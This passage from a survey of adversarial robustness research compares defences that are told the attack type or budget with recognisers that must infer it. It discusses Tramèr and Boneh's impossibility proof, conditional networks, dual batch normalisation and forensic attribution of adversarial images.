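A recogniser can hardly do better than an oracle that always names the true attack, if both use the same specialists. If the oracle would add little, there is no point in building a recogniser, however hard it is to fool. Tramèr and Boneh's proof about conflicting attack types describes an extreme case in which the oracle helps a great deal but a recogniser doesn't help at all. In real networks the oracle has usually helped less, and much of its benefit comes from knowing which images are clean.

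### A task in which the type decides everything

The proof uses an artificial task with two labels, y = +1 and y = −1, which are equally common. Each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature x₀ equals y with probability p₀, and −y otherwise.
- The weak features x₁ to x_d each follow a normal distribution with mean yη and standard deviation 1, where η = α/√d.

With p₀ = 0.95, α = 2 and d = 10,000, η is 0.02. The sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. But the sum of all 10,000 has a mean of 200 for a positive example and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time.

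The ℓ∞ attacker has a budget of 2η, or 0.04, far less than the change of 2 needed to flip the strong feature. But the attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.04, which changes each one's mean from 0.02 to −0.02 and makes them point to the wrong label. The ℓ1 attacker has a total budget of 2, exactly enough to flip the strong feature. Using it on the weak features instead would move their sum by only 2.

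A defender who knows the attack type can ignore whatever the attacker can change. Against ℓ∞ attacks, the defender uses only the strong feature and is right 95% of the time. Against ℓ1 attacks, the defender adds up the weak features and is right about 97.6% of the time, even if the attacker uses the whole budget on them.

A defender who doesn't know the type sees one of these four cases:

| True label | Attack | Strong feature afterwards | Mean of weak features afterwards |
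|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | ℓ∞ | +1 in 95% of cases | −0.02 |
| Negative | ℓ1 | +1 in 95% of cases | −0.02 |
| Negative | ℓ∞ | −1 in 95% of cases | +0.02 |
| Positive | ℓ1 | −1 in 95% of cases | +0.02 |

The top two rows differ only in the label and the attack, as do the bottom two. A positive example under ℓ∞ attack has the same distribution as a negative example under ℓ1 attack, so no classifier can tell them apart.

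The rest of the proof is short. Let a be the probability that a classifier answers "positive" on inputs like those in the top two rows, and b the same probability for the bottom two. Its accuracy is

- under ℓ∞ attack: ½·a + ½·(1 − b)
- under ℓ1 attack: ½·(1 − a) + ½·b

These add up to 1 whatever a and b are, so the average accuracy is 50%. Better attacks within the same budgets could only lower it. A classifier that ignores its input and always answers "positive" does just as well.

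Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs of attack types mutually exclusive perturbations, meaning that with two labels, no classifier can beat guessing on average across the two types. In this example, the oracle raises average accuracy from 50% to 96.3%. If the attacker picks the worse type for each example and the oracle then identifies it, the defense succeeds only if both specialists are right, which happens in 0.95 × 0.976, or about 93%, of cases.

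Adding a recogniser doesn't help, because the proof also covers a recogniser combined with its specialists. The recogniser could be quite good at detecting attacks, because the strong feature and the sum of the weak ones agree on about 93% of clean examples and disagree on about 93% of attacked ones. But a disagreement doesn't show which of the two the attacker changed. Identifying the attack type would require the label, which is what the system has to predict.

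### How far the result reaches

The same conflict appears between ℓ∞ noise and small rotations or shifts. Tramèr and Boneh model a shift as moving the strong feature to one of N positions among the weak ones. A defender who expects shifts can ignore those N positions, but then loses the strong feature, which is the best protection against ℓ∞ noise. When N is 49, which corresponds to shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, each attack type has a specialist classifier with an error rate below 10%, while any single classifier has an average error rate of at least about 42.5%. Knowing the attack type would therefore reduce the average error rate by more than 32 percentage points.

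These results depend heavily on the budgets. Tramèr and Boneh also consider an ℓ∞ budget of 1.5η instead of 2η, with an ℓ1 budget of 3 and p₀ at about 0.977. They classify each example by the sign of

3·sign(x₀) + (2/√d)·(x₁ + … + x_d).

For a positive example, the first part is usually +3, and the second averages 4 with a standard deviation of 2. The ℓ∞ attacker can lower the second part by 6. The ℓ1 attacker can turn the first part from +3 to −3, which also lowers the total by 6, and has too little budget left for much else. Either way, the classifier is still right if the second part started above about 3, which happens roughly two thirds of the time. This single classifier is right at least 65% of the time against whichever attack is worse.

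With the original ℓ∞ budget, the attacker could lower the second part by 8. That part would then have to start above 5, which happens only 31% of the time. So cutting one budget by a quarter is enough to take a generalist from mostly failing to doing fairly well. An oracle would still help, since each specialist would be right more than 95% of the time.

Tramèr and Boneh note that their task is much simpler than real data. This matters especially for recognisers, because a flipped strong feature in their task looks exactly like a genuine one, whereas an ℓ1 attack on a photograph may leave specks that few clean photographs contain. The attack types do form different distributions in Maini and colleagues' toy task, so its features, budgets or attacks must differ from those in this one. The proof shows that a recogniser can be useless, but not that it is useless for images. In the earlier CIFAR-10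 comparisons, generalists fell about 3 to 12 points short of what perfect routing could achieve, far less than 46.

### A network that takes the budget as an input

Hou and Liu (2026), in *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, measured what a real network gains from knowing the budget. Their Threat Conditional Network (TCN) is an image classifier that receives the attacker's ℓ∞ budget ε along with the image. Most of it is an ordinary network, a ResNet-18 in the main tests, with small added modules that adjust its signals to the stated budget:

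1. **Embedding.** The module turns ε into a long list of values sin(2πωε) and cos(2πωε), using many randomly chosen frequencies ω. High frequencies give quite different values for budgets that are close together, and low ones vary smoothly over the whole range.
2. **Scale and shift.** A small network reads this list and produces a scale Γ(ε) and a shift B(ε) for each channel. A channel is one of the maps of features that a layer computes from the image.
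3. **Adjustment.** The module replaces the layer's output F(x) with (1 + Γ(ε))·F(x) + B(ε).

The adjustments are small. In the second layer, Γ falls from 0.025 for clean images to −0.011 for a budget of 8/255, which shrinks the signals by about 3.5%. Γ falls in all 16 layers that Hou and Liu report. They suggest that weaker signals reduce the influence of the attacker's changes. The modules add only 4.6% to the number of weights.

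Training extends the usual formula with an average over budgets:

minimise over θ: E over ε [ E over (x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ, ε), y ) ] ]

The trainer draws a budget from 0, 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, attacks the image within it, and gives the network both the attacked image and the true budget. For the ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the budget was zero about 43% of the time and each of the other four values about 14% of the time.

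After training, Hou and Liu compared setting the budget input to the true budget, as an oracle would supply it, with always setting it to 8/255. The table shows accuracy under 20-step PGD for both settings and for the specialist trained at each budget.

| Attacker's budget | TCN, true budget | TCN, always 8/255 | Difference | Matching specialist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 93.85% | 87.44% | +6.41 | 95.09% |
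| 1/255 | 87.46% | 83.73% | +3.73 | 86.80% |
| 2/255 | 80.49% | 79.58% | +0.91 | 79.28% |
| 4/255 | 66.36% | 69.80% | −3.44 | 65.51% |
| 8/255 | 45.16% | 45.16% | 0 | 43.10% |
| Average | 74.66% | 73.14% | +1.52 | 73.96% |

Knowing the true budget raises average accuracy by only 1.5 points, and most of that comes from clean images. Over the four attacked rows, the gain is 0.3 points. At 4/255, the network is less accurate with the correct budget than with the wrong one, so the setting trained for a budget isn't always the best one for it.

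An attacker who is allowed 8/255 has no reason to use less, unless a smaller change is harder to notice. If the attacker always uses the full budget, the true value is 8/255 for every attacked image, as the fixed setting already assumes, and the oracle adds nothing to robust accuracy. It still adds 6.4 points on clean images, but a detector that separates clean from attacked images could supply the information needed for that gain without estimating the budget.

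Every change allowed at a budget of 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so a defender who prepares for the largest budget is covered for the smaller ones. With attack types such as ℓ1 and ℓ∞, preparing for one doesn't cover the other, because neither set of allowed changes contains the other at the usual budgets.

Most of TCN's lead over simpler training doesn't depend on the oracle. TCN reached 73.1% with its budget input fixed, compared with averages of 71.2% for an ordinary ResNet-18 trained on randomly chosen budgets and 69.8% for one trained only at 8/255.

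### Wrong budgets and stronger attacks

Underestimating the budget reduces accuracy much more than overestimating it. If the stated budget is zero and the attacker uses 8/255, TCN's accuracy falls by 33.5 points, from 45.2% to 11.7%. If the stated budget is 8/255 and the image is clean, accuracy falls by 6.4 points.

Suppose half of all images are clean and the rest come from an attacker using 8/255. A recogniser that identifies every clean image correctly then does worse than the fixed setting if it mistakes more than 19% of the attacked images for clean ones. Like the earlier break-even formula, this assumes that mistakes are no more common on images TCN would otherwise get right.

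A rough estimate of the attack's budget seems good enough if it errs on the high side. Hou and Liu tested TCN on attacks at budgets it had not been trained on, and gave it the next higher budget from its training. For attacks at 5/255, 6/255 and 7/255, they gave it 8/255, and TCN beat the 8/255 specialist by about three to four points.

TCN looks weaker under AutoAttack. Even when given the true budget, the ResNet-18 version scored 25.3% at 8/255, while the specialist scored 31.3%. With the larger WideResNet-28-10, the scores were 24.5% and 37.5%. On Tiny-ImageNet, the larger TCN fell behind even under PGD, with 21.8% against the specialist's 39.6%. These results, from Hou and Liu's own tables, contradict their claim that TCN consistently matches or surpasses the best specialist.

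Separate specialists show the same pattern as TCN under AutoAttack. An oracle that picked the matching ResNet-18 specialist at each budget would average 68.2% accuracy, compared with 63.0% for always using the 8/255 specialist. The oracle would gain 11 points on clean images, 9 at 1/255 and 7 at 2/255, lose slightly at 4/255, and match the 8/255 specialist at 8/255.

Hou and Liu also tried TCN on AG News, a collection of news articles that a model sorts by topic. The attacker replaced words with similar ones, and the budget limited how different the new words could be. TCN given the true budget scored an average of 50.8% over six budgets from zero to the largest, while the specialist trained at the largest budget averaged 51.3% without being told the budget.

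TCN can't estimate the budget, and Hou and Liu leave that to future work. Malik, Aremu and colleagues (2026), in *ReACT-CLIP*, tried something close to this for CLIP, a model that matches images with written descriptions. CLIP has no adversarial training here, so the defence corrects its internal features after the attack, and the best strength of correction rises with the attacker's budget. Too much correction lowers accuracy on clean images and weak attacks. Knowing the attack's strength therefore helps more than it does for TCN, where one cautious setting does well at almost every budget.

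ReACT-CLIP adds weak and then strong random noise to the image and measures how far CLIP's features move each time. Let r be the relative increase in movement from weak noise to strong. The defence makes noisy copies of the image with a noise level of

σ = 0.03 + 0.042·r,

averages their features, and moves the original features towards that average and beyond it. An r of 1 gives a noise level of 0.072, and an r of 3 gives 0.156. Malik and colleagues treat r as a measure of how much correction an image needs, not as an estimate of the budget, because the same budget disturbs some images more than others.

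Clean and weakly attacked images have overlapping values of r, so a further check determines whether to correct the image. It compares CLIP's answers before and after a slight spatial change to the image, since answers on attacked images tend to change more. Across 12 datasets, accuracy stayed at about 60% for attack budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. But the attacker in these tests targeted CLIP without the defense and did not try to produce a misleading r.

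### Knowing only whether an image is clean

If the oracle helps mostly by identifying clean images, the effect should be clear in a network with just two settings. In *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained such a network, a ResNet-18, on clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images together. Each batch normalisation layer had two versions, one for each kind of image, and the tester chose which version to use.

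Zhang and colleagues also trained networks in which only the layers' running averages, or only their learned constants, differed between clean and attacked images. The table shows some of their results for an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| What the network keeps separate | Version in use | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averages and constants | Attacked | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
| Averages and constants | Clean | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
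| Averages only | Attacked | 85.5% | 49.4% | 43.0% |
| Averages only | Clean | 89.2% | 49.5% | 43.0% |
| Nothing | Single version | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |

In the fully separated network, an oracle that picked the right version for each image would give 94.9% accuracy on clean images and 46.2% on attacked ones. Without an oracle, a defender could always use the version for attacked images, which gives 82.8% on clean images and the same 46.2% on attacked ones. The oracle therefore adds 12 points on clean images and nothing on attacked ones, much as with TCN at the full budget. However, an attacked image sent through the clean version is almost never classified correctly.

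A safer option is to use the network that separates only the averages and always run its clean version. It scores 89.2% on clean images and 43.0% under AutoAttack, without anyone having to identify the input. The oracle scores only about six points higher on clean images and three points higher on attacked ones. But this option works only for small attacks. When Zhang and colleagues trained and tested at 16/255, it scored 86.4% on clean images and 0.0% under AutoAttack.

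These results also cast doubt on the usual reason for separating the layers, that clean and attacked images produce very different averages. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the apparent difference came from comparing averages computed with different learned constants. With the same constants, the averages for clean and attacked images were no further apart than those for clean images and images with random noise as large as the attack. Separate constants alone gave roughly the robustness of the fully separated network, while separate averages alone did so only at 8/255.

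The table's last row shows that testing only with PGD can overstate robustness. The network with a single version of each layer looks about as robust as the others under PGD, but AutoAttack cuts its accuracy to 7.0%. Hou and Liu used PGD to compare the true budget with a fixed 8/255, so the differences they found may not hold under stronger attacks.

### Letting the operator decide

A recogniser has to work from an image that the attacker controls, but the system's operator may know things that aren't in the image. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Once-for-All Adversarial Training*, built a network whose operator can choose between accuracy and robustness during use. Their example is a self-driving system that should behave more cautiously in an adverse environment.

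Ordinary adversarial training can combine two losses,

(1 − λ)·L_clean + λ·L_attacked,

where λ sets the importance of robustness. The trainer normally fixes λ in advance and has to train again to change it. In once-for-all adversarial training, the trainer draws λ at random for each example from a short list between 0 and 1, uses it in the loss and also gives it to the network. The network then adjusts its channels by scaling and shifting them, as TCN later did with the budget. After training, the operator can set λ to any value from 0 to 1, including values that never came up in training.

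The method also needed two versions of each batch normalisation layer, one for λ = 0 and one for all other values. Without them, λ had little effect on the network. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, its robust accuracy stayed at about 62% as λ went from 1 to 0.1, and its clean accuracy stayed below 94%.

With both versions, one network offered a wide range of trade-offs between clean accuracy and robustness on SVHN. At its most robust setting, it correctly classified 94.4% of clean images and 62.2% of images under PGD. At its most accurate setting, it correctly classified 97.1% and 37.3%. An operator who chooses accuracy gains just under 3 points on clean images and loses about 25 on attacked ones, which raises overall accuracy only if fewer than about one image in ten is attacked. Wang and colleagues report similar ranges for longer PGD attacks and two other gradient-based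 attacks, but their tests predate the wide use of AutoAttack.

The operator's information is a limited oracle. It applies to a period or a place, not to each image, and it can be wrong. But an attacker can't change it by altering pixels, and because it comes from outside the image, Tramèr and Boneh's proof doesn't rule out a benefit. For instance, a bank might choose the robust setting after a warning about forged documents and go back to the accurate one later.

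*A Fast and Efficient Conditional Learning for Tunable Trade-Off* (2022) criticises the earlier method's training time and memory use. Its own method, FLOAT, still lets the operator make the network more or less robust, by scaling noise inside it.

### Choosing the type by hand and by machine

*Defending Against Multiple and Unforeseen Adversarial Videos* (Lo and Patel, 2020) compares using an oracle that gives the attack type with using a recogniser that has to identify it, in nearly the same network. The network labels the human action in a short video clip, choosing from 101 actions. Each of its batch normalisation layers has three branches, one each for clean clips, ℓp noise and physical attacks, which imitate objects such as stickers placed in the scene.

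Lo and Patel trained the network on clean clips, clips with ℓ∞ noise and clips with an adversarial rectangle in every frame. They also tested it on two other attacks, an adversarial border around each frame and scattered altered pixels. In one version they chose the right branch by hand, and in the other a smaller video network used the clip to compute three weights for mixing the branches. The table compares both versions with AVG, the best of their generalists, which was also trained on clean clips.

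| Attack | Branch chosen by hand | Learned selector | Generalist (AVG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 74.2% | 68.9% |
| ℓ∞ noise | 46.4% | 44.6% | 38.1% |
| Rectangle | 65.6% | 58.6% | 51.4% |
| Border | 57.0% | 44.3% | 18.5% |
| Scattered pixels | 60.4% | 53.7% | 49.6% |
| Union of all five | 40.7% | 34.8% | 17.3% |

The oracle raised union accuracy by 23 points over the generalist, and the learned selector kept about three quarters of that gain. Much of the oracle's gain comes from the border attack, which none of the three networks had trained on and which the generalist handled very badly. On the two attacks used in training, the oracle averaged 56.0%, the selector 51.6% and the generalist 44.8%. On those attacks, the oracle gained about 11 points over the generalist, and the selector kept about 60% of that gain.

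Part of the 9.5-point drop on clean clips between choosing the branch by hand and using the selector could have causes other than wrong choices. Lo and Patel trained the version with a selector end to end, with attacks that also passed through the selector, so the two versions have different weights. The selector also mixes the branches instead of picking one.

Using the wrong branch can greatly reduce accuracy. When both the attack and the classification went through the branch for ℓp noise, accuracy on rectangle attacks was 7.7%, compared with 65.6% for the right branch. By the earlier break-even formula, a selector that makes this mistake has to be right on about 75% of rectangle attacks to match the generalist. For ℓ∞ noise sent to the physical branch, the threshold is about 64%.

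All these attacks took only five steps, so stronger ones would probably lower the scores, possibly by different amounts for each network. The selector's lead varied a lot between tests. On CIFAR-10 images, its union accuracy was 36.9%, only about three points above the best generalist's 33.7%. Lo and Patel don't report an image result with the network chosen by hand, so we don't know how much being told the attack would help there.

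How much accuracy is lost by choosing the wrong branch also depends on which branch the attacker targeted. When Lo and Patel made ℓ∞ noise to fool the noise branch and then sent the clips to the physical branch, accuracy was 52.3%, higher than the 46.4% from the noise branch, which was the correct one. Accuracy fell to 23.5% only when the noise was made to fool the physical branch. An attacker therefore has to predict or cause a selector's mistakes to exploit them.

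## Whether the attack can be read from the input

A recogniser has to identify the attack type from the attacked input alone, because a deployed system never has the clean original to subtract from it and isolate the attacker's change. That change may also be faint compared with the ordinary variation between photographs. Still, most recognisers that researchers have trained do much better than chance, at least when the attacker has not tried to disguise the attack.

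### When attack types separate in theory

Liu and colleagues prove that attack types separate for a linear classifier, which labels an input x by the sign of wᵀx + b. The best attack on such a classifier is the same for every image of a class. An ℓ1 attacker puts the whole budget ε into the value with the largest weight, while an ℓ∞ attacker changes all d values by ε, each in the harmful direction. The two changes agree on one value and differ by ε on the other d − 1. They therefore move the images of that class to places

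√((d − 1)·ε²) = ε√(d − 1)

apart. For CIFAR-10 images, with 3,072 values and an ε of 0.03, the distance is about 1.7.

This comparison is odd because both attackers get the same ε. An ℓ1 attacker whose changes can total only 0.03 can hardly alter the input, so nearly all of the distance is the size of the ℓ∞ attack. The usual ℓ1 budget is 12, enough to change twelve values from one extreme to the other. If both attackers push those twelve values the same way, their changes are about 3.7 apart. The two attack types are therefore still separated at realistic budgets, but by a different distance than in the theorem.

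The separation can be much less useful for ℓ2 and ℓ∞. If all the weights have the same size, an ℓ2 attacker spreads the change evenly, just as an ℓ∞ attacker does. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 then moves each value by about 0.009, which is identical to a weak ℓ∞ attack. A recogniser could tell it from a full-strength ℓ∞ attack only by its size. Confusing the two here would do little harm, since the change is well within the ℓ∞ budget of 0.03.

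Two groups of images can differ measurably even when a recogniser can't reliably tell which group a single image came from. For example, if two bell curves have a standard deviation of 1 and averages 0.1 apart, the best possible guess about which one produced a given number is right only 52% of the time.

The more serious gap in the argument is that Liu and colleagues compare attacks on images of the same class, but a recogniser isn't given the class. In Tramèr and Boneh's artificial task, positive examples under ℓ∞ attack lie about 4.4 from positive examples under ℓ1 attack but coincide exactly with negative examples under ℓ1 attack, which makes the two attack types mutually exclusive. Attack types can therefore be far apart within every class and still be impossible to recognise.

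For a linear classifier, it is easy to work out when this happens. Suppose the two classes have the same shape and differ only in their averages. The ℓ∞ attacker moves the positive class towards the negative one by ε∞ on every feature, and the ℓ1 attacker moves the negative class towards the positive one by ε₁ on the most important feature. The two attacked classes land in the same place only if

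- the gap between the class averages equals ε∞ on every ordinary feature, and
- the gap equals ε∞ + ε₁ on the most important one.

Tramèr and Boneh's task fits this pattern almost exactly. The gap on each weak feature is 0.04, the same as the ℓ∞ budget. The gap on the strong feature is 2, the same as the ℓ1 budget, because the ℓ∞ attacker in that task does not change the strong feature.

If the ℓ∞ budget is halved to 0.02, the two attacks no longer produce matching inputs. An ℓ∞ attack brings the sum of the 10,000 weak features to an average of zero, while an ℓ1 attack on the strong feature leaves the sum averaging 200 in the direction of the true label. The sum has a standard deviation of 100. A recogniser that labels the attack ℓ1 when the sum contradicts the strong feature by more than 100 identifies the type correctly about 82% of the time. Sending each example to the matching specialist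 then gives the right label about 83% of the time, whereas no classifier could beat 50% at the original budget.

Maini and colleagues prove that attack types are distinguishable in a toy task, which must be one where the budgets don't cancel the difference between the classes so exactly. Photographs probably meet that condition, because testers choose budgets small enough that a person still sees the same object. A cat under ℓ∞ attack should therefore not look like a typical dog under ℓ1 attack. But a successful attack on a cat pushes the features deep inside a network towards "dog", so a recogniser should do better using the fine pattern of the pixels than using those features.

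### How accurate trained recognisers are

Reported accuracies for identifying the attack range from 37% to 99%, but the tasks differed widely. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, sorted attacked photographs into 17 classes. Sixteen were combinations of an algorithm, a norm and one of four budgets, and the last was a printed-looking patch. Goebel, Bunk and colleagues (2021), in *Attribution of Gradient Based Adversarial Attacks for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions*, used 13 classes, one for clean images and 12 for different settings of FGSM and PGD against two networks.

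Moayeri and Feizi, in *Sample Efficient Detection and Classification of Adversarial Attacks via Self-Supervised Embeddings*, wanted a recogniser that could learn from very few examples. Their system, SimCat, separates eight attacks, including recolouring and spatial distortion. Ciolino, Kalin and Noever (2021), in *Fortify Machine Learning Production Systems*, used only the scores that the attacked classifier gave to its 1,000 labels, not the image itself. The table compares these four with the gates of gated batch normalisation.

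| Recogniser | What it sees | Needs the clean original? | Classes | Chance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson and Emanuele | The attacker's exact change | Yes | 17 | 6% | 99.4% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | JPEG fingerprint | No | 17 | 6% | 85.1% |
| Nicholson and Emanuele | Attacked image | No | 17 | 6% | 54.8% |
| Goebel and colleagues | Attacked image | No | 13 | 8% | 92.8% |
| SimCat, 25 examples per attack | Attacked image | No | 8 | 12.5% | 40.7% |
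| Ciolino and colleagues | Classifier's scores | No | 5 | 20% | 37% (average precision) |
| Liu and colleagues, first gate | Attacked image | No | 4 | 25% | 80–89% |
| Liu and colleagues, last gate | Signals deep in the network | No | 4 | 25% | 63–69% |

A high score in this table doesn't always help a defender choose a specialist. For instance, Goebel and colleagues' attacks are all of the ℓ∞ type, so a router would send them all to the same specialist.

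### Fingerprints

The fingerprint is a way to estimate the attacker's change without the original image. Nicholson and Emanuele compress the attacked image x′ with JPEG, the ordinary format for photographs, and decompress it to get x̂. JPEG discards fine detail, including much of the attack, so the difference

δ̂ = x′ − x̂

contains a rough copy of the attack mixed with some lost detail from the picture. A network then classifies the fingerprint. The amount of compression made little difference, with 85.1% accuracy at a quality setting of 75 and 84.5% at 25. Compressed sensing, which rebuilds an image from a random sample of its pixels, gave much poorer fingerprints and only 55.4%.

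The network given the whole image scored 54.8%, and the one given the fingerprint scored 85.1%. Fingerprints are computed from the attacked image, so they contain no information that the image lacks, and the first network could in principle have learned to do the same subtraction. Its lower score therefore shows that the clue is hard to learn, not that it is missing. That score also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 15.6 points over four training runs. Goebel and colleagues' recogniser reached 92.8% on unprocessed images. It started from a network already trained on ImageNet, while Nicholson and Emanuele's started from random weights, which may explain part of the difference.

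Most mistakes with fingerprints involved small budgets, especially for ℓ2 attacks. When Nicholson and Emanuele added four more small ℓ2 budgets, between 0.1 and 0.4, accuracy fell from 85.1% to 72.1%. With the exact change instead of fingerprints, accuracy was still 97.2%. Many of these errors need not affect routing, because an ℓ2 attack at 0.2 and one at 0.3 should go to the same specialist. In that respect, the 17-class accuracy understates how well fingerprints would work for routing.

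Other features of the experiment probably make the recogniser look more accurate than it would be in use. All the attacks targeted an undefended network, and Nicholson and Emanuele kept only those that succeeded. A router would have to recognise attacks on hardened networks, where a successful change may have a different pattern. But they found that the attacks didn't form obvious groups by how much they damaged image quality, and that PGD and Square Attack tended to produce the same wrong labels, so the recogniser probably wasn't using image quality or the wrong labels to tell attacks apart.

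Goebel and colleagues tried two other ways to bring out the traces. One is a filter that compares each pixel with its eight neighbours, which removes smooth areas and leaves fine texture. The other counts how often each pair of values occurs in adjacent pixels. A clean photograph has many neighbouring pixels with nearly equal values, and an attack makes such pairs rarer. Counting pairs worked best for telling clean, FGSM and PGD images apart, with an average precision of 97.8% against 91.9% for unprocessed images. But it lost information about which network the attacker had targeted. For the weakest FGSM attacks on the VGG16 network, it misidentified the target as the other network, ResNet50, about 75% of the time.

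They also tried to estimate an attack's settings. PGD's step size was 1, 2 or 3, and the best method had a typical error of 0.54. Always guessing 2 would give an error of about 0.82 if the three sizes were equally common. The number of steps was 8, 12 or 16, and the best method had a typical error of 3.42. Always guessing 12 would give about 3.27 under the same assumption. So the recogniser learned something about step size, but its estimates of the number of steps seem no better than a fixed guess.

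A recogniser trained on attacks against one network also has to work on attacks against another. *Detecting and Recovering Adversarial Examples* (2022) tests this. One network estimates the attacker's change to the input, and a second uses that estimate to classify the attack as PGD, C&W or DeepFool (which repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between labels). The paper reports that each algorithm leaves a similar texture even when the attacked network changes. However, the test again identifies algorithms rather than attack types.

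### Recognisers with less to work from

SimCat uses SimCLR, a network trained on unlabeled photographs, to convert the image into 2,048 numbers. A linear classifier then predicts the attack from those numbers. Only the classifier needs training, which is why a few examples are enough to beat chance. Accuracy on the eight attacks was 27.1% with five examples of each, 40.7% with 25 and 58.1% with 100. The improvement from 25 to 100 examples suggests that accuracy at 25 was limited more by the shortage of examples than by how much information about the attack the image contains.

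SimCat's eight attacks include two of the ℓ2 type, PGD and C&W, so a router could again ignore some of its errors. A cleaner test on the SVHN house numbers used PGD for both ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks. SimCat reached 77.1% accuracy after 25 examples of each and 81.5% after 50, compared with 50% by chance. Since the algorithm was the same, SimCat must have used something related to the norm or the size of the change.

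Ciolino and colleagues' recogniser had much less information. It identified one of its five attacks fairly well: 77% of its guesses were correct for an ℓ∞ version of PGD. That attack had a budget of 0.1, over three times the 0.03 given to FGSM, so the recogniser may just have detected its greater strength. For the recogniser's worst class, only 18% of guesses were correct. The scores mainly show which label the attacker produced, and different attack types can produce the same label.

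### The gates inside a defence

Liu and colleagues' gates are the most relevant example for routing because they separate attack types at the usual budgets and work inside a network trained to resist those attacks. The table shows how often the first and last of the 19 gates in ResNet-20 identified each kind of CIFAR-10 image.

| Gate | Clean | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 79.7% | 85.2% | 88.7% | 84.8% |
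| Tenth | 64.2% | 73.6% | 65.7% | 74.8% |
| Last | 62.7% | 67.9% | 63.4% | 69.4% |

Accuracy falls with depth, as one would expect if the best clues are in the pixels. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to the features of the different types becoming more and more entangled in later layers. The first gate also has the advantage of convolutional layers, which can pick out local patterns, while the other gates are simpler. This may explain why the first gate is the most accurate even though Liu and colleagues found that the signals' averages in the first layer of two larger networks were almost the same for all four kinds of image. A convolutional gate can use the arrangement of the changes, which an average ignores.

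On MNIST digits, the two gates of a small network identified 90–99% of clean, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ images, but only 75–78% of ℓ1 images. This is a little surprising, because the bright specks that ℓ1 attacks leave on a black background should be easy to spot.

Whether these accuracies are high enough depends on the specialists. For ℓ∞ images wrongly sent to an ℓ1 specialist, the earlier break-even thresholds were 91% with a ResNet-18 and 66% with a much larger network. The first gate (84.8%) and the last gate (69.4%) both exceed only the lower threshold, the last by about three points.

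Recognising clean images matters even more, and the gates do it least reliably. With TCN, recognising a clean image gained 6.4 points, and mistaking an image attacked at 8/255 for a clean one lost 33.5. If half of all images were clean and TCN used a recogniser as accurate as the first gate to identify them, the system would break even when the recogniser mistook 6.4 × 0.797 / 33.5, or about 15%, of the attacked images for clean ones. The first gate misidentifies 15.2% of ℓ∞ images, so the system would roughly break even even if the gate classified all of those as clean. With the last gate, the break-even rate would be 12%, and it misidentifies 30.6%, though some of those errors are confusions between attack types.

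Liu and colleagues measured these accuracies on PGD attacks with the same settings as those used to train the gates, so the gates may have learned how PGD tends to use an ℓ1 budget rather than what ℓ1 attacks have in common. A fairer test would measure the same gates on the Brendel and Bethge attack. Liu and colleagues ran that attack on the whole network but report only the accuracy of the final labels.

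### Recognition as forensics

Much of the work on identifying attacks was meant for examining adversarial images as evidence after the event, so the attack recogniser doesn't have to help the classifier give the right answer. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran a programme called Reverse Engineering of Deceptions, which aimed to recover the tools behind an attack from the attacked examples. Goebel and colleagues took up the programme's theme, and DARPA funded Nicholson and Emanuele's research.

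Investigators can use this evidence in several ways. Nicholson and Emanuele hope that the threat of being identified would deter attackers. Ciolino and colleagues suggest blocking the accounts that send attacks and training the classifier on the most common types. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023), Yao, Liu and colleagues aim to identify the network the attacker used to make the example. If someone attacks a company's model with images made on a substitute model, the images might reveal what kind of substitute it was.

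Yao and colleagues built 135 image classifiers by combining five designs with three filter sizes, three activation functions and three levels of sparsity (the share of weights set to zero). They attacked the classifiers with seven algorithms and trained a network to infer these four properties from the results. They found that the network could recover the properties and identify the substitute model used to create a transferred attack. This would help trace an attacker's methods, but a defender doesn't need it to choose between an ℓ1 and an ℓ∞ specialist.

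Gong, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *Reverse Engineering of Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations*, try to recover both the original image and the attacker's change. An ordinary denoiser wasn't good enough. After it had cleaned the attacked images, the classifier gave only 42.8% of them the same label as the originals. Gong and colleagues therefore train their denoiser with two goals:

1. The recovered image should be close to the original, and the classifier should give both the same label.
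2. When the estimated change is added to the original, the classifier should make the same mistake that it made on the attacked image.

The second goal forces the denoiser to capture the part of the change that caused the error, which shows an investigator what the attacker was trying to do and which parts of the picture mattered. If the recovery works well, the attack type also matters less for defence, because an ordinary classifier could label the recovered image, as in purification, with no need to choose a specialist.

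In text, an attacker has to replace words or alter characters, which can leave misspellings or odd phrasing. Researchers have trained classifiers to infer from such text what kind of change the attacker made, which words were changed, and how much access the attacker had to the target model.

Forensic work can use a much less accurate recogniser than routing, because an investigator can combine many examples. Suppose a recogniser distinguishes three attack types, is right half the time, and splits its mistakes evenly between the other two. If an attacker sends 100 images of one type and the errors are independent, the most common answer will be correct more than 99% of the time. A router has to act on each image as it arrives, and would be wrong on about 50 of them.

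But identifying the algorithm does little to identify the attacker. Goebel and colleagues list four public software packages that contain FGSM and PGD, and anyone can download them. Recognising the tool would narrow the search for the attacker only if they used an unusual one or left other traces.

### Attackers who try to hide the type

Almost all of these accuracies are for attacks that weren't designed to fool the recogniser. Nicholson and Emanuele say they didn't test adaptive attacks, or whether an attacker could make the classes hard to tell apart. Goebel and colleagues used standard FGSM and PGD, and Ciolino and colleagues took their attacks from a public package. Gong and colleagues included adaptive attacks, but their system recovers the image instead of naming the attack type.

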